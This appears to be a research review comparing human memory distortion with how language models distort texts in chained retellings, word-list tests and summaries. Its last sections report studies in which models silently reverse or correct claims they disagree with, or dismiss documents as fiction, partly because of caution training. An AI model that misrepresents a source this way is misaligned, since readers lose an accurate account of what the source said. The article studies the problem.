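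Toxicity, meaning rude and hostile language, was an exception. It had a stronger attractor than length, difficulty or positivity, and its scores quickly fell to nearly zero. Companies train models to avoid such language, and this training appeared to strengthen the attractor when models were compared before and after it. But the attractor was in much the same place before the training, perhaps because companies had already filtered the text from which the models learned.

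GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. This passes the test of whether distortion depends on the reteller, at least for length, because random error would not make one model's texts consistently grow and another's shrink. A single retelling often predicted the final result poorly. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3, but after nine steps its versions were more toxic.

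### A news article after a hundred retellings

A text's toxicity and length can change while its facts stay the same. Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked the facts in the 100 Gemini chains that began with an invented article about library renovations. Each chain was 100 steps long. The article reports that the city of Riverside will spend $4.7 million on three libraries. It names the library director, the mayor and a councilman who voted against the plan, and it gives the results of a survey.

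Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the number of surviving details barely changed. The city's name survived in every chain, the City Council in half of them, and the 6–3 vote in 30 percent. Cautious wording, such as the councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. Quotations and percentages typically lasted no more than three steps. When the model had to present the information to a human reader, it restored almost nothing.

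The article shrank from 195 words to about 50 but stayed on the same subject. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model mostly deleted facts and did not replace them with generic content. This is evidence of shortening rather than rationalization, since Bartlett's participants also left things out but added reasons and familiar details of their own. The instruction to share the important parts encouraged shortening, because the model had to select what to keep at every step.

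But the conclusion depends on the length of the texts and a computer's measure of their overall similarity, and neither would reveal a few invented details in a short text. Ghafouri and Ferrara printed the final texts they showed to readers, and several contain changes that deletion alone can't explain.

| Subject | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | A councilman fears cost overruns and mentions a parks project that went 40 percent over budget | The library project itself faces possible overruns "of up to 40%" |
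| Sweeteners and weight | People's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere" | People typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day |
| Speakers on campus | Four perspectives on whether universities should host controversial speakers | Universities use "a four-pillar framework" |
| A new job | The writer's last day in the old job is March 15 | The new job starts on March 15, and the writer wants housing near the light rail line |

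In the text about libraries, one politician's argument has become a forecast. The model dropped the councilman and the parks project, and attached the 40 percent figure to the only project left. Anyone checking only for the figure would count it as a surviving detail. The text also says the project began in January 2024, although the article gave no year.

The text about sweeteners is closer to what Bartlett described. The original says vaguely that preferences might shift, and the chain turned this into a specific, commonly given reason why sweeteners may not help people lose weight. The housing search also fills a gap, because somebody who moves to Seattle for a job will usually need somewhere to live. Each example is one text out of a hundred, so they show that the model sometimes adds such details, but not how often.

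The order in which the facts disappeared also comes from one article and one model. The article mentions Riverside first and takes place entirely there, so any sensible summary would keep the name. In a report on a survey, the percentages might have lasted longer than the place name. Ghafouri and Ferrara expect their general findings to apply to other models but did not test any.

### Do different texts end up alike?

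One article can't show convergence, so Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely cautious to extremely assertive. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 retellings, their averages all lay within 0.6 points of one another, around 4.4. By the measure of Perez and colleagues, this is a slope of roughly 0.1 and a strength of roughly 0.9. The texts that began as assertive still ended slightly higher on average (4.54) than the cautious ones (4.29).

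Deletion could produce much of this shift toward moderate confidence, even if the model has no prior for it. If a model removes "perhaps theoretically" from one text and "undeniably" from another, both become plain statements, which score near the middle of the scale. The printed ending of one very assertive text fits this explanation. It is a plain statement that people use sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight, with no added doubt.

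The two printed texts about sweeteners became similar in tone but not in content. The cautious one ended by suggesting that sweeteners may work less well than people hope, and the assertive one by describing what people use them for. If content had converged too, the chains would have arrived at the same view of whether sweeteners work. So this experiment provides strong evidence of an attractor for certainty, but not for what the texts claim. (Changes in certainty also occur when a model rewrites a text only once.)

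Retelling changed how disagreements were presented, though the model rarely took a side. One text described three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data, each involving trade-offs. By the end, only 0.9 of the three perspectives, on average, could still be recognized by their key words. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" became 74 percent more common, and numbered lists appeared where the original had none. The printed example lists "three primary trade-offs", but the third mostly restates the first.

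This is replacement, as Ghafouri and Ferrara also note, and it resembles the conventionalization that first interested Bartlett. The model takes a description of what different people think and gives it the usual form of a briefing. In the text about campus speakers, the new form introduces the false claim that universities have adopted a framework with four pillars. The original says that people weigh four considerations differently, and nothing in it suggests such a framework.

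Two of the texts each contained two stronger and two weaker arguments. The stronger ones were mainly those that come to mind easily, such as free speech and safety in the debate about speakers. Of their key phrases, 25 percent survived, compared with 14 percent for the weaker arguments. This difference mostly disappeared when each argument went through a chain alone. These results are some evidence that familiar material survives better, but only when a text contains more than the model can keep. Arguments for and against a proposal survived equally well.

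Emotional language weakened in every case, but unevenly. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts announcing the same change of job, each more excited than the last. On a scale from 1 to 7, the most excited post fell from 6.8 to 3.7. The second most excited fell from 5.1 to 1.5, ending below a post that had started much calmer. The range of scores narrowed, but the posts did not converge on a single level.

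In another set of posts, anger, anxiety and joy each remained the main emotion in at least 89 percent of the chains. Disgust remained in only 4 percent and usually changed to hope. People also failed to preserve disgust in the large retelling study by Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke, so the model and people may share this tendency. The change to hope is less certain, because the language model that judged the posts had to choose one of five emotions and could not label a text neutral. It would probably have labeled a bland note about a new job hopeful.

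The largest change in anxiety came after the chain had ended, when the model rewrote the posts for a human reader. The share of posts that were anxious was still 96 percent after 100 retellings, but fell to 27 percent after this single rewrite, and most of the others now sounded hopeful. Audience also mattered for people in the experiment where students wrote for either a police officer or a friend.

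### What readers notice

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of five reader experiments and showed them either original texts or texts from the end of a chain of retellings. Readers found the retold texts about sweeteners more credible. On a seven-point scale, the credibility rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 when the original was cautious and from 3.4 to 4.3 when it was assertive. Readers also thought the retold versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence.

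However, the two originals were easy to improve on. One called the link between sweeteners and weight "merely hypothetical", and the other called its own claims "beyond question". Most editors would have toned down both. The experiment would have to start with ordinary writing to test whether retelling makes such writing more credible.

Readers of the retold library article answered 42 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for readers of the original. Almost none of those who read the retold version knew how many jobs the project would create or who had called the timeline unrealistic. The retold text contained neither fact, so the result measures what the chain removed rather than how well people remember what they read. The gain in credibility and the loss of facts come from different texts, so the experiments don't show that readers trusted the same text more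 while learning less from it.

Readers could tell in several respects that something was missing. They rated the library article as less sufficient for forming an opinion, the discussion of campus speakers as much less balanced, and the posts about a new job as less genuine. But readers can notice that a text is thin without noticing that it is wrong. They were not asked whether they now believed that the libraries might go 40 percent over budget, and they could not have told from the retold article that the figure belonged to another project.

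### Loops and endless variation

A chain can be stable in its facts and tone while its wording keeps changing. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tracked wording by having models rephrase 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news reports 50 times each. The model stays the same throughout such a chain, unlike when a model is retrained on its own output, which can make rare material disappear from what it produces.

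When a model always chose the most probable next word, its chain usually fell into a loop within a few steps. Qwen 2.5 alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Given the same sentence, Llama 3.1 alternated between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one. Each loop is a kind of attractor, but a very local one, because the sentence is still about a prologue and Qwen's loop includes the original wording.

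This shows a limit of the Bayesian account. The starting text stops affecting where a chain ends up only if every starting text can eventually lead to the same set of texts. Geng and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this for a language model. If one sentence leads to a loop about prologues and another to a loop about the weather, the outcome will always depend on the starting sentence.

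Chatbots normally choose partly at random among the probable next words, and with this setting the chains rarely settled. Geng and colleagues extended the chains to 500 steps with GPT-4o-mini. The median chain produced 72 to 125 different sentences, depending on the type of text. In the last 50 steps, about two thirds to three quarters of the chains still produced a new sentence. The researchers also used the first half of each chain to calculate how often each sentence should appear in the long run. These calculations predicted the second half no better than the sentence frequencies from the first half did, so even 500 steps were not enough for the chains to reach a stable pattern.

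This is consistent with the stability that Ghafouri and Ferrara found after 20 steps. They counted facts, and a model can express the same nine facts in very many ways. Loops also become rarer as texts get longer. When Geng and colleagues used whole paragraphs, a chain seldom repeated a paragraph exactly, although individual sentences often recurred.

### How much depends on the instruction?

If models drift because the task gives them freedom, they should drift more slowly in a task that allows no omissions, such as translation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly translate English documents into another language and back. In chains of 100 rounds with a Llama model, factual accuracy declined gradually, while the Gemini chains lost most of their facts early and then levelled off. Losses were fastest when the other language did not use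 the Latin alphabet, and Thai was the worst case.

A gradual loss that depends on the language looks more like accumulated translation errors than a pull toward typical content. The accuracy scores can't settle this, because they measure how many facts a text has lost or changed but not whether the new versions are more typical than the old ones. Mohamed and colleagues found that better prompts reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

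*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) tested the effect of the instruction by repeating Liu and colleagues' telephone-game experiment with GPT-3.5. In the original, each model had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The replication sent 20 messages through chains of 15 models, five times each. It compared the original instruction with one only to relay the message and one to be as inaccurate as possible.

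Without the request for accuracy, messages moved away from the original meaning significantly faster. *The PIMMUR Principles* also reports no statistically significant difference between the neutral instruction and the request for inaccuracy (p = 0.079). It would be surprising if a model that merely relays a message distorted it as much as one that is trying to, and the data don't establish this. The p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the test could have missed a real difference.

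*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the request for accuracy as a flaw because it hides how models behave when nobody steers them. This criticism is fair if the aim is to simulate how rumors spread among people, who seldom receive such instructions. But the same result is encouraging for anyone who needs a faithful retelling, since four words in a prompt made a measurable difference.

The paper also raises a problem for telephone games with newer models. Given the instructions from 576 simulated social experiments, six recent models correctly identified the purpose in 65 percent of cases. A model that recognizes a telephone game might distort the message because its training text describes such games as usually ending in distortion. An instruction that mentions a previous and a next AI agent, like the one Ghafouri and Ferrara used, could reveal the purpose.

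When Bergman and Roediger retested people after a week, strict instructions no longer helped, because people can't accurately retell what they have forgotten. A model can reread the previous version at every step, so asking it to be accurate can help more. But it can check its retelling only against that version. Once one model has attached the 40 percent to the libraries, the next can copy the sentence perfectly and still pass on the mistake.

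## Does a model misremember a text that it can still read?

If people distort stories mainly because they must rebuild them from memory, a model that can still read the original should distort them much less.

### How a model looks up a word

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words when predicting the next one. For each word in the context, the model computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. It also computes a query for its current position, compares it with every key, and combines the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best.

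Some attention components, called induction heads, use this search to copy. They find where the current words occurred earlier and make the word that followed them more likely. If the source contains "five men in a canoe" and the model has just written "five men in a", an induction head can make "canoe" more likely than "boat", even if "boat" is the more common word.

A language model can look up strange words in a text almost as accurately as familiar ones. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a list of facts about which person was in which place and asked it about each. When they replaced the names of the people, the places or both with nonsense strings, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 96.8 percent.

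### Memory as compression

People can't store a transcript of everything they read. According to *Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories* (2018), many memory errors arise because the brain compresses experiences and discards some detail, much as a program does when it shrinks a photograph. Any such compression requires a measure of how much each possible error matters, and in this account that measure comes from general knowledge. Remembering "canoe" as "boat" is a minor error because the meaning hardly changes. Memory therefore favors the gist, or general meaning, of a passage over its exact words. This fits the finding, described in *Statistical Mechanics of Semantic Compression* (2025), that people forget the wording of a text much faster than its meaning.

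Spens and Burgess (2024) simulated this idea with two networks in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*. One network stands for the hippocampus, the part of the brain that quickly records new events. It stores an event as a few general concepts plus any details that those concepts predict poorly. The other stands for the neocortex. It rebuilds the event from this record and fills in the rest from what it has learned. Storing more details makes recall more accurate but takes more space. When the second network rebuilt handwritten digits, they looked more typical than the originals, and examples of the same digit became more alike.

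Another simulation, *GENESIS* (2025), separates the compression that occurs when a person first perceives an event from the compression that occurs when memory stores it. The people who "read" the illegible notice beside Bartlett's gate presumably made their mistake when they perceived it, before they stored it in memory.

In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026), Spens and Burgess used a language model, Mistral 7B, to rebuild short stories. Their system first condenses each story into a vector, a list of numbers that takes up no more room in the model's input than a single word. It can then add the phrases that the model predicts least accurately from that vector.

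In one of the 500 stories the researchers tested, Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job and arrives an hour late. When the system stored only the vector, its reconstruction said that Jane overslept, missed her alarm, and then got lost looking for the office. When the researchers gave the model only the story's opening sentence and asked why Jane was late, it guessed a traffic delay and called this a common reason. The model relied more on common reasons for being late when it had less of the source.

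The system also changed where stories end. Spens and Burgess cut some stories off early and extended others past their natural ending. The system tended to complete the truncated stories and trim the extended ones, as people do when they remember videos edited in the same way. One story breaks off while a guitarist is auditioning for a band, and in the rebuilt version he gets in. Neither random error nor shortening alone would produce both changes.

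They then simulated Bartlett's experiment. They trained five copies of Mistral 7B on 1,000 Wikipedia articles each, with a different subject for each copy, and then trained every copy on "The War of the Ghosts". They gave each copy the opening words and let it continue. In the retelling by the copy trained on health articles, a doctor bandaged the man's wound. In the sports copy's version the men played football, and in the nature copy's version a party went out to hunt caribou. On average, the retellings moved closer to the articles that each copy had been trained on.

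This is strong evidence that distortion depends on the reteller, because the five copies differed only in what they had read and the researchers could predict the direction of each copy's distortions. But the story was no longer in the context window, so the copies had to produce it from their training. They also received only its first few words, so some of the additions may be ordinary attempts to continue a story rather than changes to a remembered one. The experiment shows that a language model has something like schemas and uses them when it can no longer read the source.

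### A word that was never on the list

Psychologists test for errors of gist by having people study lists of words that are all associated with a missing word, called the lure. A list might include "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". In the first experiment of *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995), which built on earlier work by James Deese, people who recalled a list immediately after studying it included the lure 40 percent of the time.

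In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists and found that some produced the error much more often than others. People also make the error more often when asked whether they saw a word than when asked to recall the list unaided.

Compression explains the error well. A memory that keeps little more than "words to do with sleep" doesn't record whether "sleep" was one of them. In Spens and Burgess's 2024 simulation, recall also often included lures, and more often for longer lists, as it does in people.

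The test suits language models because each question has one right answer and the expected error is known beforehand. Questions about unrelated words show whether a model simply says yes too often. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models twelve lists in one message, then asked about 168 words, one at a time. They repeated the test with 30 versions of the instructions.

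The three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), accepted at most 1.1 percent of the lures. People accepted about 70 percent in an earlier study of the same lists. The smaller models accepted between 7 and 32 percent. But the worst of them, Qwen2-7B, accepted unrelated words as often as lures, so a shared theme can't explain its mistakes. Only Gemma 2 9B made the same kind of error as people at a sizeable rate, accepting 20 percent of the lures and none of the unrelated words.

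GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than the larger open models when Cao and colleagues had it study 120 words from eight lists. It recognized every word it had studied, but it also accepted 11.4 percent of the lures and 5.3 percent of other new words. This six-point difference is in the same direction as the human effect but small compared with the human rates, though Cao and colleagues call the result highly consistent with the human effect. Two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every lure in the same test, so resistance to the error doesn't simply increase with a model's ability.

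### Compressed stores bring the error back

Many search systems represent each word or passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near others with a similar meaning. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, stored the 24 published word lists in this form. They counted a word as remembered if its similarity to the list exceeded a cutoff set just high enough to reject all unrelated words. The system accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3 percent).

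A simplified example shows why moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Suppose "bed", "rest" and "dream" score 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, and the cutoff is 0.85. If "sleep" lies at the average of their positions, and the score is a simple projection of position, then "sleep" scores 0.90 and the system accepts it. A cutoff high enough to exclude "sleep" would also exclude "bed" and "rest", which really were on the list. A companion paper, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), proves this in general for systems that score words this way.

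Barman and colleagues emphasize that 58.3 percent is close to the human rate, which they give as 55 percent. But that human rate comes from a recall test, whereas their system only had to accept or reject words. In the study that de Langis and colleagues used, people accepted about 70 percent of the lures. A different embedding model, with its own cutoff, accepted only 5 of the 24 lures. So the close match is partly luck, although the tendency to confuse lures with studied words is real.

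*The Price of Meaning* also gave the same lists to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in its context window, and the model rejected every lure. Barman and colleagues attribute this to the model's access to the literal sequence of words, which allows exact matching and which human memory lacks. Keyword search also rejected every lure, but it agreed with similarity search on only 15.5 percent of queries, because it can't find a passage that expresses the same idea in other words.

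The best evidence comes from hybrid models, which keep both kinds of record: an attention store with an entry for each word, and a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had such models read a word list, then deleted one of the two records before asking about the lure.

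| Model | Recurrent state only: lures accepted | Recurrent state only: unrelated words accepted | Attention store only: lures accepted | Attention store only: unrelated words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 29% | 20% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 60% | 56% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 32% | 11% |

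With both the recurrent state and the attention store intact, all six models rejected every lure. With only the recurrent state, they accepted lures 28 to 88 percentage points more often than unrelated words. With only the attention store, the gap was 0 to 21 points. Falcon-H1-7B still accepted many lures in that condition, but it accepted nearly as many unrelated words, so most of those errors weren't due to gist.

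The two records also differed when the researchers asked for the value of an entry in a short dictionary. The four models they tested most thoroughly never found it from the recurrent state alone, but found it 64 to 99 percent of the time from the attention store alone. The pattern reversed for an instruction to answer in a particular language. Models with only the recurrent state usually followed the instruction, while those with only the attention store almost never did, even though they could often name the language when asked.

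A model is not trained with half of its record deleted, so the deletion could itself cause errors. To address this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another. The facts in the answers came from the text in the attention store, and the language usually came from the other text. This strengthens the evidence for a division of labor between the two, but the researchers did not repeat the word-list test this way.

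The experiment also suggests that knowledge from training isn't enough to keep models from wrongly reporting "sleep". The word lists are famous, and models may have learned from textbooks that asking about "sleep" is a trick. But deleting the attention store doesn't change what a model learned in training, so if that knowledge were enough, the models should have avoided the error with the recurrent state alone.

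Errors of gist therefore seem to come with compressed storage, and a model that can still read the text can largely avoid them. This conclusion is safest for tasks with short lists and yes-or-no questions, which are much simpler than retelling a document.

### The right parts in the wrong combination

A model can make mistakes about a longer text even when the text is in view. Cao and colleagues gave 980 pairs of invented objects and places to GPT-4.1, then asked it about those pairs and 980 new combinations of the same names. Some objects appeared with only one place and others with as many as twenty. The model wrongly accepted 17 percent of the new combinations for objects with one place and 52.5 percent for objects with twenty. It recognized at least 97 percent of the real pairs in both cases.

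False acceptances also increased during the test, from 13 percent among the earliest questions to 65 percent among the last. Each question added to the context, so the model had more and more similar text to search. It still recognized the real pairs, so it had not lost the facts, but it had become worse at telling whether two familiar names belonged together.

Hybrid models made a similar mistake when they had only the recurrent state. Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32 percent of absent words whose two halves had both appeared in the list, such as "sunlight" after "sunflower" and "moonlight". It accepted at most 18 percent when only one half had appeared.

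Wrong combinations differ from the distortions that Bartlett described because they don't lean toward the expected. An invented object is no more typical of one invented place than of another. These errors resemble the change in the library article, where a 40 percent overrun moved from a parks project to the libraries. But that article mentioned only two projects, so too many similar facts are very unlikely to have caused the change.

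*The Price of Meaning* reports a stricter limit. Qwen2.5-7B almost always found a fact in its context window when there were fewer than 100 similar facts, but almost never when there were more than 200. GPT-4.1 recognized its real pairs among 980, so the limit varies with the model and the task. Recognizing a pair is also easier than producing a fact on request.

### Copying competes with stored knowledge

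Models sometimes contradict a short, accurate text in their input. The design of a transformer suggests how this can happen.

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads bring in information from other words, and a feed-forward network then adjusts the result. Feed-forward networks seem to hold much of what a model learned in training. The attention heads and feed-forward networks both add to a running total from which the model predicts the next word, so the source and the model's general knowledge can make different words more likely.

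In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) measured these contributions in Llama-2-7B, using responses based on accurate and relevant documents. Human annotators had already marked which responses contained hallucinations. To measure the use of the source, the researchers compared the meaning of each generated word with the meaning of the source words that an attention head weighted most. To measure the use of stored knowledge, they calculated how much each feed-forward network changed the probabilities of possible next words.

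Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 scored higher for use of the source in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. Feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the predictions more in hallucinated responses. The difference in use of the source is less informative than it looks, because a hallucination departs from the source by definition.

Sun and colleagues therefore also interfered with the model. They added noise to the heads that specialize in copying, and they amplified the feed-forward networks that they had linked to hallucination. Either change made the model worse at predicting the faithful responses, more so than the same change in other parts of the network. Strengthening the copying heads and weakening those feed-forward networks made the model's answers more truthful.

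The copying heads had usually attended to the right part of the source. In most cases, the model lost the information afterwards, while composing the response. This is like a person who looks at the correct line of an open page and writes something else.

*InterpDetect* (2025), which builds on ReDeEP, also links hallucinations to late layers that add too much stored knowledge while attention gives the source too little weight. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) extends the approach to sources that are networks of linked facts, and notes that hallucinations often occur even when the search has found the right material.

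This evidence does not yet show that the model's errors are schema-driven. The score for stored knowledge measures how much a feed-forward network changes a prediction, not whether the new word is more typical than the old one. Replacing an unusual fact with a common one would raise the score, but replacing it with an equally unusual one could raise it too.

Stored knowledge doesn't always override the text in the context. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) identifies an internal signal that shifts a model between copying from the context and recalling what it learned in training. The signal has this effect across 27 kinds of factual relation, and pushing a model toward copying is easier than pushing it toward recall. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) uses this tendency by training models on answers that reuse much of the source's wording.

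Other researchers regard copying as the problem. According to *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), models can rely so heavily on a supplied text that they suppress correct knowledge from their training. The paper describes a training method that helps a model use that knowledge when the text is wrong. This is useful for answering questions, but a faithful retelling of a witness's account has to keep the witness's mistakes, and a model trained this way may correct them.

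### What shortening adds

A model that can look up a text perfectly still has to decide what to leave out when it summarizes. Suppose it must retell the young man's refusal to join the war party in ten words. Attention can retrieve both of his excuses exactly, that he has no arrows and that his relatives don't know where he is. But nothing in the tale shows which excuse matters more, so the model has to choose using what it has learned about stories, and it would probably keep the one about the relatives.

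The model must also write words that it can't copy. To join two distant sentences, for example, it needs a "because" or a "but" that may not be in the source. The source often gives little information about how its facts are connected or which are important, so the model's expectations should influence how it selects, links and rewords facts more than they influence the names and numbers it copies. This would help explain why familiar arguments had a clear advantage in the Gemini chains only when they appeared in a text with other arguments.

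A summary serves as a compressed memory for any reader who no longer has the original, such as the next model in a chain of retellings or a chatbot that keeps only short notes of earlier conversations. The model can reread the whole summary, but if the summary records only that Jane was late for work, the model has to guess why.

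## Do the errors in a single summary lean toward the expected?

Studies that count errors provide most of the evidence on whether a model's expectations shape a single summary, and their results depend on what each study counts.

### What counts as an error

*Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a sentence in a summary as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it. A sentence can fail this test by contradicting the source, as when a retelling of "The War of the Ghosts" has the young man die at sunset, or by adding to it, as when a soul leaves his mouth. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) calls these errors contradictory and baseless hallucinations, respectively.

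Some additions are true. A summary of the tale might correctly mention that Franz Boas published it in 1901, though that isn't in the tale. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates such additions from fabricated ones, which neither the source nor general knowledge supports. A true addition is still unfaithful because it misleads readers about the source. If a witness says that a man got out of "the mayor's car" and the summary correctly supplies the mayor's name, readers will think the witness knew it.

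Checking each sentence of a summary can't reveal what the summary left out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for omissions by changing the source. For example, it replaces "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" with "nearly two thirds" and has a language model calculate the probability of the original summary given each version of the source. The probability should change more if the summary reports the figure than if it omits it. Somebody still has to choose which facts to check, because the method doesn't determine which ones a summary ought to include.

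Other errors fall between these classes. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists several that make a summary hard to judge, including dropped qualifications, hypothetical cases presented as facts, causes the source never states, and separate pieces of information merged into one. Moving the 40 percent cost overrun from a parks project to the libraries is a merger of this kind. Dropping "may" from a sentence omits only one word but makes the claim stronger than it was in the source.

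### How often summaries go wrong

Early neural summarizers made many errors. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports a test of three systems in which 25 percent of the summaries contained hallucinated content. Systems that had to condense a news article into one sentence did worse. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues had people check such sentences, and only 26.9 percent of those from a summarizer built on the language model BERT were faithful to the article. Another 7.8 percent were true but not faithful to it, and over 90 percent of the system's hallucinations were false.

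Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found instead that much hallucinated content was true. They examined individual names and other entities rather than whole summaries, which may explain part of the difference. They separated true additions from false ones by comparing the probability a general language model gave an entity with the probability given by a model trained for the task. A true addition that the article doesn't support presumably comes from what the system learned in training. A false addition may come from there too, if it is a plausible guess, so whether an addition is true doesn't reveal its cause.

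Recent models make far fewer errors on easy texts. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models write one-sentence summaries of 940 short documents. The documents made claims that the models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. In tests in May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each reported the claim faithfully about 99 percent of the time.

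This figure is not directly comparable with the 2020 figure. Each document stated its main claim in three places, and the score depended only on whether the summary reported that claim. A summary with a wrong date or an invented name could still pass. GPT-4o was also already two years old. The 99 percent is most useful as a baseline, because the researchers also gave the models nearly identical documents whose claims were false.

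### A French athlete with a Japanese name

An earlier experiment, reported in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), made the source unusual in a subtler way. The researchers replaced each person's name in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies with that of someone from another country, but left everything else the same, including the stated nationality. One paragraph describes Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France. After the researchers changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, the summarizer BART wrote that the athlete was "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

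BART gave the person the nationality that matched the new name in 27 percent of summaries with Asian names and 13 percent of those with European names. The rate was below 4 percent for names from Africa and the Americas. Another summarizer, PEGASUS, made this error less often (4.6 percent of summaries with Asian names), apparently because it copied much longer stretches of the source.

Ladhak and colleagues also measured the models' associations between names and countries by having them complete "[Name] is a citizen of" without any biography. The countries that the models predicted best from names were also the ones they most often invented in summaries, with a correlation across countries of about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS. Random errors would not follow the models' associations so closely. This is strong evidence on direction, the first of the five tests, because it includes the independent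 measure of what is typical that Bartlett lacked.

Memorized biographies probably don't explain the pattern, because the researchers found a similar one when they repeated the test with names that did not come from Wikipedia. The error rates were 26 percent for Chinese names and 2 percent for French ones. Retraining BART on other collections of news summaries made the errors much rarer, but they still followed the model's associations, with correlations above 0.9.

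BART and PEGASUS are much older and weaker than current chatbots, and a modern model would probably copy "from France" correctly. The experiment shows how a summarizer can distort a source toward the expected, but it doesn't measure how often current models do so.

### Claims that the model rejects

Zahraei and colleagues more recently tested how models treat unfamiliar or implausible material. They wrote each of the 940 documents in two versions, one with a claim that models accept and one with a claim that conflicts with it. The wording was otherwise identical, and both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. In one pair, the accepted version gives the integral of x³ as x⁴/4 + C, and the other gives it as x⁴ + C.

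With the conflicting claims, the rate of faithful summaries fell from about 99 percent to 83 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 79 percent for GPT-4o and 67 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows results by subject from a slightly different run, without a general instruction to be helpful. A silent reversal is a summary that reports the opposite of the source without any sign of a change. For example, if a document says a study proved that 2 + 2 = 5, the summary says the study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4.

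| Model | Facts and mathematics: reported unchanged | Facts and mathematics: silently reversed | Health, science and social groups: reported unchanged | Health, science and social groups: silently reversed | Contested questions: reported unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 8.5% | 66% | 18.9% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 7.7% | 62% | 14.8% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 4.4% | 39% | 1.3% | 96% |

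Companies train chatbots to avoid spreading dangerous health advice or prejudice, so many of the changes in those subjects may reflect caution rather than expectation. Caution is a less likely explanation for changes to harmless facts and mathematics, so those results are better evidence. On these subjects, models silently replaced the unexpected claim with the expected one in about 4 to 9 percent of summaries. They reported nearly everything as written on contested questions, where they presumably had no firm expectation.

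The overall failure rates are harder to interpret because the scoring was strict. A summary failed if it weakened the claim with a phrase such as "according to the document", which a careful human summarizer might well use for a study claiming to prove that the Sun orbits the Earth. Claude's most common failure on harmless subjects, in 25 percent of summaries, was to report the claim and then correct it. Readers can see such a correction and still learn what the source claimed, which they can't do when a summary silently reverses the claim.

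When the instructions told Claude to reason before summarizing, it faithfully reported only 10 percent of the conflicting claims, often because it described the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment. The participant who decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan similarly gave puzzling material a familiar explanation. Claude was partly right to be suspicious, because the researchers had invented the documents. But it also treated true claims with the same suspicion, and its faithfulness on those fell to 42 percent.

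The errors also depended on the model's training. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed 6 percent of the conflicting claims about health, science and social groups. After further training on pairs of better and worse responses, it reversed 47 percent. Removing safety examples from a smaller model's training made it more faithful on these subjects but slightly less faithful on harmless ones. The researchers conclude that errors on harmless subjects come mainly from the model's knowledge.

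Few real documents are as extreme as these. In a test with 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, models mostly softened the claims and silently reversed only two in 4,592 responses. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the models did this because the posts stated their claims less forcefully. An unusual but possible statement, such as a witness's report of snow in June, would better test whether summarizers change ordinary surprises.

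### From "may" to "is"

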